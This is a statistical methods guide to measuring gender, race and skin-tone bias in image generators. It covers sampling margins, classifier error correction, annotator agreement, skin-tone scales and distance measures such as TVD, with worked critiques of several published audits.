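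The formula doesn't work when every image shows the same group. None of the nurses in Vandewiele and colleagues' study were men, and for 100 images with no men the formula gives a margin of zero. But a generator that shows 3% men would produce 100 women in a row about 5% of the time. As a rule of thumb, zero cases in *n* images is compatible with a true share of up to about 3/*n*. OpenAI made 20 images per prompt for its 2025 addendum, and more than half of its prompts for individuals gave the same sex all 20 times. Some of those prompts may well have had a true share of 10% for the other sex, since a set of 20 images would then include none of that sex 12% of the time.

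Measures of distance from an even split have a related problem, because chance always adds to them. A perfectly balanced generator will differ from 50% by about 4 percentage points on average in samples of 100, and by about 9 in samples of 20. Friedrich and colleagues marked this chance level on their charts so that readers could compare each skew with what chance alone would produce.

The margin also assumes that the images are independent evidence about the question. A thousand images from "a headshot of a librarian" are good evidence about that prompt. As evidence about how a generator shows librarians in general, they all share whatever the word "headshot" contributes, and making more of them doesn't average it out. If the true share varies between wordings with a standard deviation of *t*, and the tester uses *k* templates, the margin is roughly

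1.96 × √(*t*²/*k* + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

This treats the templates as a random sample of the wordings people use. With *t* at 10 points and a share of 50%, it gives:

| Sample | Margin |
|---|---|
| 100 images from one template | 21.9 points |
| 1,000 images from one template | 19.8 points |
| 100 images spread over five templates | 13.1 points |
| 1,000 images spread over five templates | 9.3 points |

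A hundred images spread over five prompt templates are better evidence about an occupation than a thousand from one template. Balestri's GPT Image 1.5 results are an extreme example of how much the number of prompts matters. The simple formula gives a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points for the 1,600 images, but the margin is at least 32 points if the four prompts are treated as a sample of the ways to ask for a person.

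### A worked study: four versions of Stable Diffusion

Gupta and Brown made 20 images for each combination of five templates, 20 occupations and four versions of Stable Diffusion, 8,000 in all. They ran every version with the same settings and 20 seeds. Ten of the occupations were historically male and ten historically female.

DeepFace, the classifier Gupta and Brown used, labelled 76.4% of the people as men. The percentage would have been higher with more engineers and fewer librarians on the list of occupations, because men were 57.6% of the people in the historically female jobs, which implies about 95% in the historically male ones. The list is balanced, however. The labour figures they used average almost exactly 50% women across the 20 jobs, so a generator that matched those figures would have shown about 50% men.

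| Version | Men | Women compared with labour figures | Prompt-sensitivity index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | −27.1 points | 9.6 points |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | −27.6 points | 12.0 points |
| SDXL | 81.0% | −31.2 points | 12.0 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | −20.4 points | 13.3 points |

The first two versions are statistically indistinguishable, and version 3 Medium improved on them only unevenly. Its teachers and social workers were 45% men, down from more than 70% in each earlier version, but its pilots were 98% men, up from between 80% and 88%.

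The overall share of men is 76.4%, but the paper's confidence interval for it, 75.1% to 78.7%, is centered on 76.9%. The interval is also about as wide as one for 2,000 images should be, so it may belong to version 1.5 alone, for which the formula gives 75.2% to 78.8%. For all 8,000 images, the formula gives 75.5% to 77.3%. The correction doesn't affect the conclusion, and the corrected interval still covers only these prompts and occupations.

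The prompt-sensitivity index is the standard deviation of the share of men across the five templates, averaged over the occupations. Gupta and Brown conclude from its rise that newer versions are more sensitive to wording. But each template has only 20 images per occupation, so the shares would differ even if wording had no effect. Chance alone gives a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/20), or about 11 points, when the true share is 50%, about 9 points when it is 80%, and about 3 when it is 98%. The typical occupation in the study was around 30 points from an even split, so chance accounts for about 9 points of the index.

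Version 1.5's score of 9.6 is therefore barely distinguishable from no sensitivity at all. Version 3 Medium's 13.3 is probably too high to be chance, because averaging over 20 occupations removes most of the noise. Standard deviations combine as squares, so removing the chance part leaves very roughly 3 points for version 1.5 and 10 for version 3 Medium. Gupta and Brown seem to be right about the increase, but most of the index for the oldest version is noise. (Reusing the seeds probably made the chance differences between templates somewhat smaller than this, which would leave more room for a real effect.)

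The result for nurses is a bigger worry. DeepFace labelled 40% of SDXL's nurses as men, but Vandewiele and colleagues found no men among 500 SDXL nurses and Hammad and Sowah found none among 50, both labelling the images by eye. Sampling error can't explain a difference that large. Different prompts may have contributed, and so may image size, because Gupta and Brown generated images at 512 × 512 pixels and SDXL's developers built it for 1024 × 1024. DeepFace may also have labelled many women as men. Gupta and Brown ran it with a setting that returns a label even when it finds no face, so their statement that every image had a detected face is weak evidence that it did. Of the 50 images they checked by eye, only two or three would have been nurses. The 57.6% figure for historically female jobs is therefore the least reliable of their main results. The results for programmers and firefighters,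 nearly all of whom were men in every version, are much more reliable.

All four versions are old, so the study can't show how current generators depict people. Gupta and Brown also added 100 images from OpenAI's GPT-image-1, covering five occupations with one template. Based on the figures for each job, about 70% showed men, compared with 84% for the Stable Diffusion versions on the same jobs. (The paper gives 68.5%, which isn't possible with 100 images.) OpenAI has since replaced that model several times. The two commercial generators Balestri tested leaned in opposite directions on the same prompts, so results from one company's models are a poor guide to another's.

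The study does show that a newer version of a generator can be worse than the one it replaces, which is a good reason to test each release. Anyone repeating it on a current model should keep the five templates but draw new seeds for each one, generate images at the model's normal size, and count those in which the classifier finds no face.

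## Labelling the people in the images

Before a tester can count the women among 100 generated surgeons, someone has to decide which surgeons are women. Every percentage in an audit depends on these labels, so a labelling error can look just like a skew in the generator.

The labels record perceived attributes, so "woman" in an audit means only that viewers or a program took the figure for a woman.

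Only some categories can be judged reliably from a picture. *BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 47,040 prompts, uses two sexes because nobody can reliably infer a non-binary gender from a picture. It leaves out "Hispanic" because the category covers people of many different appearances. This is reasonable, but it means the benchmark's labels can't be compared with the Hispanic column in American labour statistics.

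### People, face classifiers and vision-language models

Human viewers are the natural standard for a perceived attribute because people look at the images. But they are slow, and they label some categories inaccurately. In a check for *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, 19 raters identified white, Black and Asian faces correctly 89% to 97% of the time, but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with one another. The study had already merged those three groups because its classifier struggled with some of them.

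Testers also have to decide what to do when annotators disagree. For *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026), three annotators labelled the perceived gender of generated people. If they disagreed or were unsure, the researchers generated new images until all three agreed. Every image then had a clear label, but the procedure removed androgynous faces from the sample. It's better to keep such images and report them as unclear.

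Most large audits use programs to label the people in the images. FairFace is a classifier trained on photographs chosen to balance race, gender and age, and DeepFace is a free collection of face-analysis models. CLIP, a more general model, scores how well a picture fits a piece of text, so a tester can use it to choose between "a man" and "a woman". *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) compared the three on 1,832 generated faces. The group named in each prompt, such as "a group of three Black women", served as the correct answer.

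| Classifier | Race correct | Gender correct |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 95.7% | 99.7% |
| CLIP | 95.3% | 99.9% |
| DeepFace | 87.7% | 92.7% |

*Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) also found FairFace more accurate than DeepFace on both traits. These conditions were fairly easy, though, because the comparison of the three classifiers used only four racial groups, and a generator prompted for a Black woman may well produce a more clear-cut face than one prompted for "a person".

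Gupta and Brown also used the classifier DeepFace. They checked 50 of its labels by eye and found 48 were right, but with so small a sample its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 86% to 99%, so we can't tell from this whether DeepFace did better on their images than in this test. An error rate of 7% is also far too low to explain why DeepFace labelled 40% of SDXL's nurses as men. If DeepFace was at fault, it must have done much worse on those images than on the ones in this test.

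Vision-language models, which answer written questions about a picture, are a newer option. Luo and colleagues tested several, along with CLIP, on 1,000 generated images that ten trained annotators had labelled. The best general-purpose model, InternVL, agreed with the annotators on sex every time, on race 74% of the time and on age 82%. After further training on the FairFace photographs, it reached 98.6% for race and 95.2% for age. Luo and colleagues avoided ordinary face classifiers because these can confuse the main subject with people in the background.

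CLIP got sex right for only 87% of the images in that test, compared with 99.9% in the other. Cropping may explain the difference, since the 1,832 faces had been cut out of their scenes. A classifier's published accuracy applies to the images it was measured on, so testers should measure it again on their own images.

### Agreement beyond chance

When there is no certain answer, testers measure how well the labellers agree. The plain percentage can mislead when most images show the same group. Suppose two raters label the same 100 portraits:

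| | Rater B: man | Rater B: woman |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: man** | 85 | 5 |
| **Rater A: woman** | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 portraits. But each rater used "man" 90% of the time, so even labels handed out at random in those proportions would match on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of the portraits. Cohen's kappa compares the agreement beyond chance with the most that was possible:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

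A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each rater had labelled half the portraits as women and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80. The lower figure reflects real disagreement about which portraits show women, since at least one rater saw a woman in 15 of them and both did in only five. If both raters label every image "man", kappa is undefined, because the formula divides by zero.

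Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to more than two raters, and on an ordered scale it can give small disagreements less weight than large ones. Among FairFace, CLIP and DeepFace, alpha was 0.94 for both race and gender. High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right, since programs trained on similar photographs can make the same mistakes.

### Correcting the count

If the tester knows how often a classifier errs, they can correct the total without knowing which images it got wrong. Let *p* be the true share of women. The hit rate *h* is the share of women that the classifier labels as women, and the false-positive rate *f* is the share of men that it labels as women. The observed share *q* is then

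*q* = *p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*.

Suppose 10% of the people in 1,000 images are women, and the classifier labels 90% of women and 97% of men correctly. It finds 90 of the 100 women, but also labels 27 of the 900 men as women. The observed share is 117 in 1,000, or 11.7%. Solving the equation for *p* recovers the true share:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*h* − *f*) = (0.117 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) = 0.10.

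The same classifier can overstate or understate the share of women, depending on how many there are.

| True share of women | Observed share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 11.7% |
| 50% | 46.5% |
| 90% | 81.3% |

The two kinds of error cancel only when the true share is about 23%. At both ends of the table, the classifier makes the generator look less skewed than it is. Teo and Cheung (2021) called this the "pinching effect" in *Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*. As a classifier gets worse, its labels become more random and the measured shares move closer together.

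The correction divides the sampling margin by *h* − *f*, which makes the margin about 15% wider here. Uncertainty about *f* matters more. If the tester estimated the 3% from three errors among 100 men, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 8.5%. With an observed share of 11.7%, the corrected share would then be anywhere from 12% down to 4%. When women are rare in the images, the tester therefore needs to check many men to estimate *f* precisely enough.

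Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, built this correction into a method called CLEAM. To test it, they had online workers label about 9,000 images from each of two older face generators, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion. The table gives the share of women for three of their cases, with the error as a percentage of the true share.

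| Generator and classifier | True share | Classifier's count | Corrected by CLEAM | Error before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, ResNet-18 | 64.2% | 61.0% | 63.8% | 4.98% → 0.62% |
| StyleGAN2, VGG-16 | 64.2% | 53.2% | 63.6% | 17.13% → 0.93% |
| Stable Diffusion ("an individual"), CLIP | 18.6% | 20.3% | 18.7% | 9.14% → 0.05% |

With the VGG-16 classifier, which was right about 86% of the time, a generator that favoured women looked almost balanced. (Putting the published error rates for CLIP into the formula gives 18.3% for the last row, so the correction there may be less exact than it looks.)

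Teo and colleagues also noted that some earlier papers reported fairness improvements of 0.3% to 2.4%, which is less than the errors they found. This is a good reason for caution, but the improvements may still be real. If the classifier has the same error rates on two generators, the observed difference between them is the true difference multiplied by *h* − *f*, so it is too small but in the right direction. The comparison fails if the newer generator's faces are easier or harder to classify than the older one's.

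CLEAM handles only traits with two values. For more categories, testers can use a table of how often the classifier gives each label to each group, and solve the resulting simultaneous equations to estimate each group's share. The estimates are then least reliable for small groups, because even a low error rate on a large group can give a small group's label to more images than actually belong to it.

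### Error rates from photographs

Teo and colleagues measured their classifiers' error rates on photographs of celebrities and applied those rates to generated faces. This worked well, probably in part because the generators, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, were trained on the same collection of photographs. A current generator's faces may differ from the photographs in lighting, make-up or how strongly they signal gender.

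A classifier's error rates can be higher or lower on generated faces than on photographs. The classifier in the example has a hit rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 3% on photographs. Suppose again that 10% of the generated people are women.

| False-positive rate on generated faces | Observed share | "Corrected" with the rates from photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.0% | 17.2% |
| 3% | 11.7% | 10.0% |
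| 0% | 9.0% | 6.9% |

The correction removes little of the error in the top row and makes the result worse in the bottom row. A correction can make results worse in practice because generated faces are sometimes easier to classify than real ones. In the tests for *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, FairFace got gender right for 97% of photographs and for nearly all the generated faces. If a correction gives a negative share, the error rates are probably wrong or the sample is too small.

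That study measured labelling accuracy on generated faces by naming the gender, race and age in the prompt and checking the labels against them. This takes little effort, but it counts a correct label as an error whenever the generator ignores the prompt. The faces may also be clearer than those from prompts that don't specify these traits.

The safer method is to hand-check a random sample of the audit's own images from each group, those the classifier labelled "woman" and those it labelled "man". In the example of 1,000 images, people would find that about 77% of the 117 images labelled "woman" and about 1.1% of the 883 labelled "man" show women. That gives 90 + 10 women, which is the true 10%, and no photographs are needed. These percentages can't be reused for another prompt, because they depend on the share of women in the images. If half the people were women, about 97% of the same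 classifier's "woman" labels would be right.

### Skin tone

Auditors need to measure skin tone separately from race, because people of the same race vary widely in skin tone. They often use the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to describe how skin reacts to the sun. *Skin Color Measurement from Dermatoscopic Images* (2025) summarises the scale as running from type I, which always burns, to type VI, which never burns. Auditors can't tell from a picture whether someone burns, so they in effect use the six types as a scale from light to dark. Used this way, the scale distinguishes dark tones poorly.

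The Monk scale, by the sociologist Ellis Monk, has ten tones with a reference colour for each. It describes appearance directly, but people find it hard to apply. For *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) gave annotators reference pictures and ten pages of instructions. On a sample of 1,000 people in photographs, they chose exactly the same tone 38.8% of the time and came within one tone 88% of the time.

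Krippendorff's alpha for those labels was still 0.935. Near misses lower alpha only slightly, and the sample had 100 people from each of the ten tones, so most differences between people were much larger than the disagreements between annotators. The same annotators would probably score lower on images of mostly light-skinned people.

Programs can measure colour directly instead. They usually find the skin pixels, average them and convert the result to CIELAB, a colour system in which distances roughly match the differences people see. *L\** is lightness from 0 to 100, *a\** runs from green to red, and *b\** from blue to yellow. The program can then pick the closest Monk reference colour or calculate the individual typology angle (ITA), which is higher for lighter skin:

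ITA = arctan((*L\** − 50) / *b\**) × 180/π.

Skin with *L\** = 70 and *b\** = 20 has an angle of 45°, which dermatologists would usually class as light. If dimmer lighting lowers *L\** to 55 and changes nothing else, the angle falls to 14°, which they would class as tan. The formula also ignores *a\**, so it misses differences in redness. Some researchers divide the angle into six bands and call them Fitzpatrick types, as *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025) describes, although the angle does not measure how easily skin burns.

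Lighting can change the apparent tone a lot. According to Matias and colleagues, someone with the darkest Monk tone can look like tone 3 under intense light. An existing colour-based program picked the right tone for 12% of their test photographs, compared with 10% for guessing. Their own neural network, which uses the whole picture, got 43% exactly right and 87% within one tone. It did worse when given only the skin, probably because the surroundings help to reveal the lighting. The Monk reference colours have a similar weakness. *A Lightweight Differentiable Method for Real-Time Skin Rendering and Digitization* (2026) points out that their lighting was uncalibrated.

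To label skin tone in a generated image, the tester has to choose between measuring the colour of the pixels, which depends on the lighting in the image, and estimating the tone that a viewer would perceive. A real person's skin tone could be measured with an instrument held against the skin, but a generated person has no skin to measure.

### Race labels and skin tones in Gemini and GPT images

Balestri's audit from early 2026 shows why it helps to measure both race and skin tone. DeepFace labelled 96.4% of the 3,200 people as white (95.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and 96.9% for GPT Image 1.5). It labelled none of Gemini's 1,600 people as Black, and 38 of GPT's.

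DeepFace's errors are unlikely to explain such a lopsided result. If 20% of the people had really looked non-white, DeepFace would have had to mislabel at least 82% of them as white. An error rate that high is hard to believe for Black or East Asian faces, but less so for Latino and Middle Eastern faces, so the exact figure is less reliable than the overall finding.

Gemini's and GPT's images had nearly the same mix of race labels but very different skin tones, so an audit that recorded only race would have missed the difference. For "a person", the average Monk tone was 5.1 for Gemini and 3.5 for GPT. Colour measurement put 71% of Gemini's people in Fitzpatrick type III or darker, compared with 6% of GPT's.

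Some of that difference may come from make-up and lighting. Balestri corrected each image's colours using the brightest parts of the background and excluded the eyes and lips from the measurement. But the generators often gave women blush and warm-toned make-up on the cheeks, which counted as skin and made the measured tone darker. Women made up 99% of Gemini's images of "a person" and 36% of GPT's. Comparing skin tones separately for women and men would remove part of this effect, though Gemini produced only four men for that prompt.

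### A vision-language model as the judge of skin tone

*Colorism in Multimodal AI* (Maurya, Shukla and Panat, 2026), from a student workshop at the EACL language-technology conference, used a vision-language model to label skin tone. The researchers first tested three models and 60 volunteers on photographs of 19 people whose Monk tones were known. Kappa here measures agreement with the known tones when tones are grouped into light (1–3), medium (4–6) and dark (7–10).

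| Labeller | Average error in tones | Correct group | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.93 | 81% | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.98 | 79% | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.35 | 71% | 0.57 |
| Best volunteer | 1.20 | 72% | 0.60 |
| Average volunteer | 1.46 | 59% | 0.34 |

GPT-5 mini did better than every volunteer. However, the volunteers answered an anonymous web survey advertised at a Munich university, so they are a poor substitute for trained annotators. The test also covers only 19 people, however many photographs there are of each.

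The team then asked three image generators for an identity-card portrait of someone in each of 210 occupations, "from a high income family" or "from a low income family". Each request came in two versions, one of which also asked for a neutral expression, a plain background and no make-up. GPT-5 mini labelled all 2,515 usable portraits. It put 96.4% of the high-income portraits in the lighter half of the Monk scale, compared with 69.4% of the low-income ones. On average, skin in the low-income portraits was darker by 1.6 tones for GPT-5 Image mini, 1.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and 0.8 for Grok 2 Image.

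The averages are more reliable than the percentages. GPT-5 mini is typically off by about one tone, but random errors largely cancel out when averaged over hundreds of portraits. The percentages depend on dividing the scale between tones 5 and 6. Many of the low-income portraits were close to that line, so an error of one tone could move them to the other half. The test on photographs grouped tones 4 to 6 together, so it reveals little about how accurately GPT-5 mini separates tone 5 from tone 6.

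The labeller may also be biased by the same stereotype. GPT-5 mini saw the whole portrait, and worn clothes or a poor setting might have led it to choose a darker tone for the same face. The plain-background prompts partly address this, and with them the income difference was still between 0.6 and 1.5 tones. Maurya and colleagues acknowledge that they checked the labeller on photographs but not on generated faces. A direct test would put the same generated face in expensive and cheap clothes, under the same lighting, and check whether the label changes.

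## Measuring the gap

Once every image has a label, the tester has two lists of shares, one for the images and one for the reference. If there are only two groups, one subtraction is enough to compare the lists. With five groups there are five differences, and testers usually want to summarize them in one number, although any single number loses some information.

### One example, several measures

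Suppose a tester runs the prompt "a person" 100 times and compares the results with a reference close to the American population, with Hispanic people counted as a separate group.

| Group | Reference | Images | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58% | 80% | +22 points | 1.38 |
| Hispanic | 19% | 5% | −14 points | 0.26 |
| Black | 12% | 4% | −8 points | 0.33 |
| Asian | 6% | 11% | +5 points | 1.83 |
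| Other | 5% | 0% | −5 points | 0 |

The difference in points is the easiest measure to read, but it doesn't show how large the gap is relative to the group's size. A five-point difference nearly doubles the share of Asian people and removes the "other" group altogether. The ratio of shares shows this, but not how many images are involved. Asian people have the highest ratio in the table because of five extra images, compared with 22 for white people.

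Some researchers measure the ratio between two groups in the images without comparing it to a reference. *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems* (2023) divided the share of women by the share of men and counted a generator as biased if the result was below 0.8, a threshold known as the 80% rule. To pass, a generator has to show women as at least 44% of the people in its images. It would fail if it matched the real share of women among American surgeons, but would pass if it showed only women.

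*Total variation distance* (TVD) combines all the groups. With *P* for the shares in the images and *Q* for the reference shares, it is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TVD = ½ Σ |*P* − *Q*| = ½ × (0.22 + 0.14 + 0.08 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.27.

A TVD of 0.27 means that 27 of the 100 images would have to show someone from a different group for the set to match. But TVD doesn't show which groups are overrepresented or underrepresented. A set with 27 too many Asian people and 27 too few white people would also score 0.27.

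*Kullback–Leibler divergence* comes from information theory:

D(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*Q*) = 0.31 bits.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how strongly the average image counts as evidence that the set came from this generator and not from the reference population. It has no upper limit, and it changes if the tester swaps the two lists of group shares. In the direction used here, a group that never appears in the images adds nothing to the sum, so the missing "other" group affects the result only indirectly, by inflating the shares of the remaining groups. If the lists are swapped, the missing group makes the result infinite.

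*Jensen–Shannon divergence* avoids the infinity. The tester averages the two lists, measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each list from that average, and takes the mean of the two results. In bits it runs from 0 to 1, and here it is 0.09. Readers need known cases to compare this with, because 0.09 can look small even though 27 images in the set are wrong. Some software returns the square root, which here would be 0.30, so a report should say which version it uses.

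*Entropy* describes how evenly the images spread over the groups. Scaled to run from 0 (one group only) to 1 (equal shares), it is

−Σ *P* log *P* / log *k*,

where *k* is the number of groups. The example scores 0.43. Entropy doesn't use the reference at all, and it doesn't depend on which group is which. If the 80 white people and the 11 Asian people traded places, the score would stay the same.

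The *chi-square goodness-of-fit test* asks whether chance could explain the gap. For each group, the tester squares the difference between the observed and expected number of images and divides by the expected number:

χ² = 22²/58 + 14²/19 + 8²/12 + 5²/6 + 5²/5 = 33.2.

With five groups, a generator that matched the reference would have a χ² above 9.49 only 5% of the time, and would reach 33.2 about once in a million times. The test needs about five expected images in every group to be reliable, and this example barely meets that requirement. χ² doesn't show how large the gap is, because it also grows with the number of images. Suppose 10,000 images match the reference except that 60% show white people and 17% show Hispanic people. Then χ² is 28, which is very strong evidence of a gap, but the TVD is only 0.02.

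The next table compares the example with a generator that gives all five groups equal shares and with one that matches the reference exactly.

| Measure | Example | Equal shares | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| TVD | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.31 bits | 0.60 bits | 0 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.09 bits | 0.14 bits | 0 |
| Entropy | 0.43 | 1 | 0.75 |
| χ² with 100 images | 33.2 | 108 | 0 |

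The equal-shares generator has the highest possible entropy but is further from the population than the mostly white generator on every other measure. Someone who reports only entropy is in effect using equal shares as the reference, perhaps without noticing.

For most audits, the TVD and the table of differences are probably enough. The table shows which groups account for the TVD, and a chi-square test or a simulation shows whether the gap could be due to chance.

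### What a perfect generator scores

The "exact match" column is slightly misleading, because 100 random people almost never match their population exactly. Chance always adds to a TVD, just as it adds to a distance from an even split. The average score of a generator whose true shares *Q* equal the reference is approximately

0.4 × Σ √(*Q*(1 − *Q*)/*n*).

The square root is the usual standard deviation of a share. A chance error averages about 0.8 standard deviations, and the ½ in the TVD formula halves this to 0.4. For the five groups above and 100 images, this gives 0.4 × (0.049 + 0.039 + 0.032 + 0.024 + 0.022), or about 0.07.

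| Images | Average TVD of a perfect generator |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 |

A TVD of 0.07 from 100 images is therefore no evidence of a gap, and a ranking of three generators at 0.05, 0.07 and 0.09 could easily be due to chance. To check a score, a tester can have a computer draw 100 people at random from the reference, repeat this many thousands of times, and count how often the TVD is at least as high as the observed score.

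Subtracting 0.07 from every result would overcorrect when the true gap is large. Chance is then about as likely to shrink each difference as to enlarge it, so the errors mostly cancel. The example's 0.27 needs hardly any correction.

### An audit against US census data

*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, by Mucher, Pham and colleagues at the University of Virginia, uses TVD as its main measure. The researchers' prompts described a person by occupation ("A person who works as a..."), place ("A person from...") or surname ("A person with the last name..."). American courts and agencies have long treated all three as clues to race in discrimination cases. In each prompt, the researchers also requested a plain, ID-style photograph of one person. They used 50 prompts of each kind and generated 100 images per prompt, for a total of 15,000 images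 from each model.

The researchers tested Flux Schnell (from the German company Black Forest Labs), Google's Imagen 4 Fast and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. They chose these fast, cheap versions of larger models partly because of cost. For each prompt, they calculated the TVD between the images and the matching US Census Bureau figures, then averaged the results across prompts.

| Prompts | Flux Schnell | Imagen 4 Fast | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo |
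|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.299 | 0.325 | 0.412 |
| Occupations | 0.330 | 0.313 | 0.420 |
| Surnames | 0.302 | 0.299 | 0.523 |
| All | 0.310 | 0.312 | 0.452 |

These distances are far above the chance level. For a typical prompt, about 31 of the 100 people from Flux or Imagen would have to belong to a different group, as would about 45 of the 100 from Stable Diffusion.

The difference between Flux and Imagen is too small to distinguish from chance. The standard deviation of TVD across prompts was 0.174 for Flux and 0.155 for Imagen, so with 150 prompts each average has a margin of error of 0.025 to 0.028. Mucher and colleagues report much narrower intervals, such as 0.309 to 0.320 for Flux, and each average is near the bottom of its interval. They may have calculated the intervals by resampling the images within each prompt. The intervals would then be narrow because they reflect chance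 variation in the images but not the choice of prompts, and they would sit high because resampling adds chance variation, which raises TVD. Stable Diffusion's lead of 0.14 is too large for either source of variation to explain.

The choice of prompts also limits what the averages mean. The researchers picked the occupations, places and surnames in which each racial group is most strongly represented. These prompts are good for testing whether a model responds to such clues, but 0.31 isn't an estimate of the gap for ordinary American jobs or towns. The models did best with names closely tied to a national origin, and "Schmidt", "Chen" and "Kim" all had TVDs below 0.1 in every model. For surnames more common among Black Americans, such as "Charles", the models produced too few Black people.

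Flux and Imagen have almost the same average TVD, which hides a difference in how they represent Black people. Of the three models, Imagen fell furthest short of the census on this group. Only 172 of its 15,000 images received the label "Black", although the researchers had deliberately included places like Baltimore and Memphis. Imagen didn't reach the census share of Black people for any prompt where that share was above 5%. Stable Diffusion showed too few white and Hispanic people, and too many Asian people for prompts such as "a CEO" and "an actor". That mix is closer to the world's population than to America's, so a worldwide reference might have changed the ranking.

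The labels came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a vision-language model that had to pick one of five categories. Two of the researchers labelled 300 random images as a check. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.786 between the two people and averaged 0.715 between each person and Gemini. For the Hispanic label, agreement among all three was only 0.463 on Fleiss' kappa, which allows for more than two raters. When they disagreed about that label, the alternative was "white" in 59% of cases and "Asian" in 33%.

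Relabelling five images in 100 can change a TVD by up to 0.05, which is another reason to ignore the 0.002 difference between Flux and Imagen. Gemini also tended to label people as Hispanic when the researchers saw them as white, so the finding that Imagen showed too many Hispanic people for place names may be partly a labelling error. Stable Diffusion showed too few Hispanic people despite this bias, which makes that result more credible.

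### Why the model furthest from the census had the widest range of skin tones

Stable Diffusion had the worst match with the census but produced the most varied skin tones and the darkest on average. Both results are possible because the TVD used here to measure the match depends only on the race labels. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026), which tests a way of steering generators towards a chosen target, likewise doesn't assume that matching a target for race will match one for skin tone.

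The labels and skin tones gave different results here for two reasons. Stable Diffusion scored worse on TVD because it showed too few white people, which doesn't narrow the range of skin tones. The skin of people labelled Black also differed greatly between models, with an average CIELAB lightness of 31.5 for Stable Diffusion, 48.0 for Flux and 50.1 for Imagen. Imagen also gave Hispanic and Asian people lighter skin than the other models did. Its narrow range therefore comes partly from showing few Black people and partly from how light it made everyone's skin.

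A wide range of skin tones isn't necessarily an accurate one. The census doesn't record skin tone, so there is no reference to measure against, and darker lighting in Stable Diffusion's pictures could account for some of the difference. Rankings also often change with the trait. In *INFELM* (2025), an evaluation of older generators, DALL-E 3 did best on gender but comparatively poorly on skin tone, while Openjourney v4, a fine-tuned model, did best on skin tone but had a strong gender bias.

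Mucher and colleagues also checked whether Black people's skin in Flux's images was lighter for better-paid occupations, and found no statistically significant relationship.

Stable Diffusion's images showed varied skin tones but were otherwise rather uniform. The researchers measured how alike two images are with cosine similarity, which compares the lists of numbers a neural network produces for each image and is close to 1 for near-duplicates. On overall appearance, Stable Diffusion's images averaged 0.614, Imagen's 0.592 and Flux's 0.500. Stable Diffusion gave one person from Oakland and one from Queens nearly the same face.

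The pictures of Black people were also more alike than those of other groups, most clearly in Flux. For Imagen, the faces with the darkest skin had an average similarity of 0.405, compared with 0.183 for those in the next band. But the darkest band had only 40 faces, and if many of them came from the same few prompts, the prompts could explain part of the resemblance.

### OpenAI's figures for GPT-4o

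In its March 2025 addendum on GPT-4o's image generation, OpenAI compared the model with its predecessor, DALL-E 3, rather than with a reference distribution. It measured entropy and the share of prompts with "heterogeneous" outputs, meaning that 20 images from the same prompt included at least one person outside the most common group. The table gives the results for prompts about individuals, with DALL-E 3's in brackets.

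| Trait | Largest group | Entropy | Heterogeneous prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 79% men (86%) | 0.27 (0.17) | 46% (35%) |
| Race | 67% white (90%) | 0.36 (0.13) | 85% (52%) |
| Skin tone | 59% light (90%) | 0.50 (0.18) | 96% (61%) |

GPT-4o did better than DALL-E 3 in every cell, but the figures for sex look inconsistent at first. A 79/21 split has an entropy of 0.74, not 0.27:

−(0.79 × log₂ 0.79 + 0.21 × log₂ 0.21) = 0.74.

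The 0.27 is evidently the average entropy across prompts, while 79% is the share of men across all the images. If 79 prompts in 100 gave only men and the other 21 gave only women, the overall split would still be 79/21, but the average entropy would be 0. An average of 0.27 means that most prompts leaned heavily towards one sex.

The table also allows a rough estimate of how heavily the images favored one sex. For 54% of the prompts, all 20 images showed the same sex, so the entropy was 0. If OpenAI calculated both measures from the same images, the remaining 46% must have averaged 0.27/0.46, or about 0.59, which is the entropy of an 86/14 split. So even the prompts that produced both sexes were typically far from balanced.

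The prompts differed less from one another in race than in sex. The overall racial mix has an entropy of about 0.53, compared with an average of 0.36 for individual prompts. Most prompts probably produced a white majority.

The heterogeneous share is a weak test because one exception in 20 images is enough to pass it. A prompt that produces a woman 5% of the time has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of producing at least one in 20 images. With 100 images, it would pass more than 99% of the time. Two companies' shares are therefore comparable only if they generated the same number of images per prompt. A prompt can also pass while leaving out a group entirely. For skin tone, 96% of GPT-4o's prompts were heterogeneous, but the share of people in the "very dark" category rounded to 0%.

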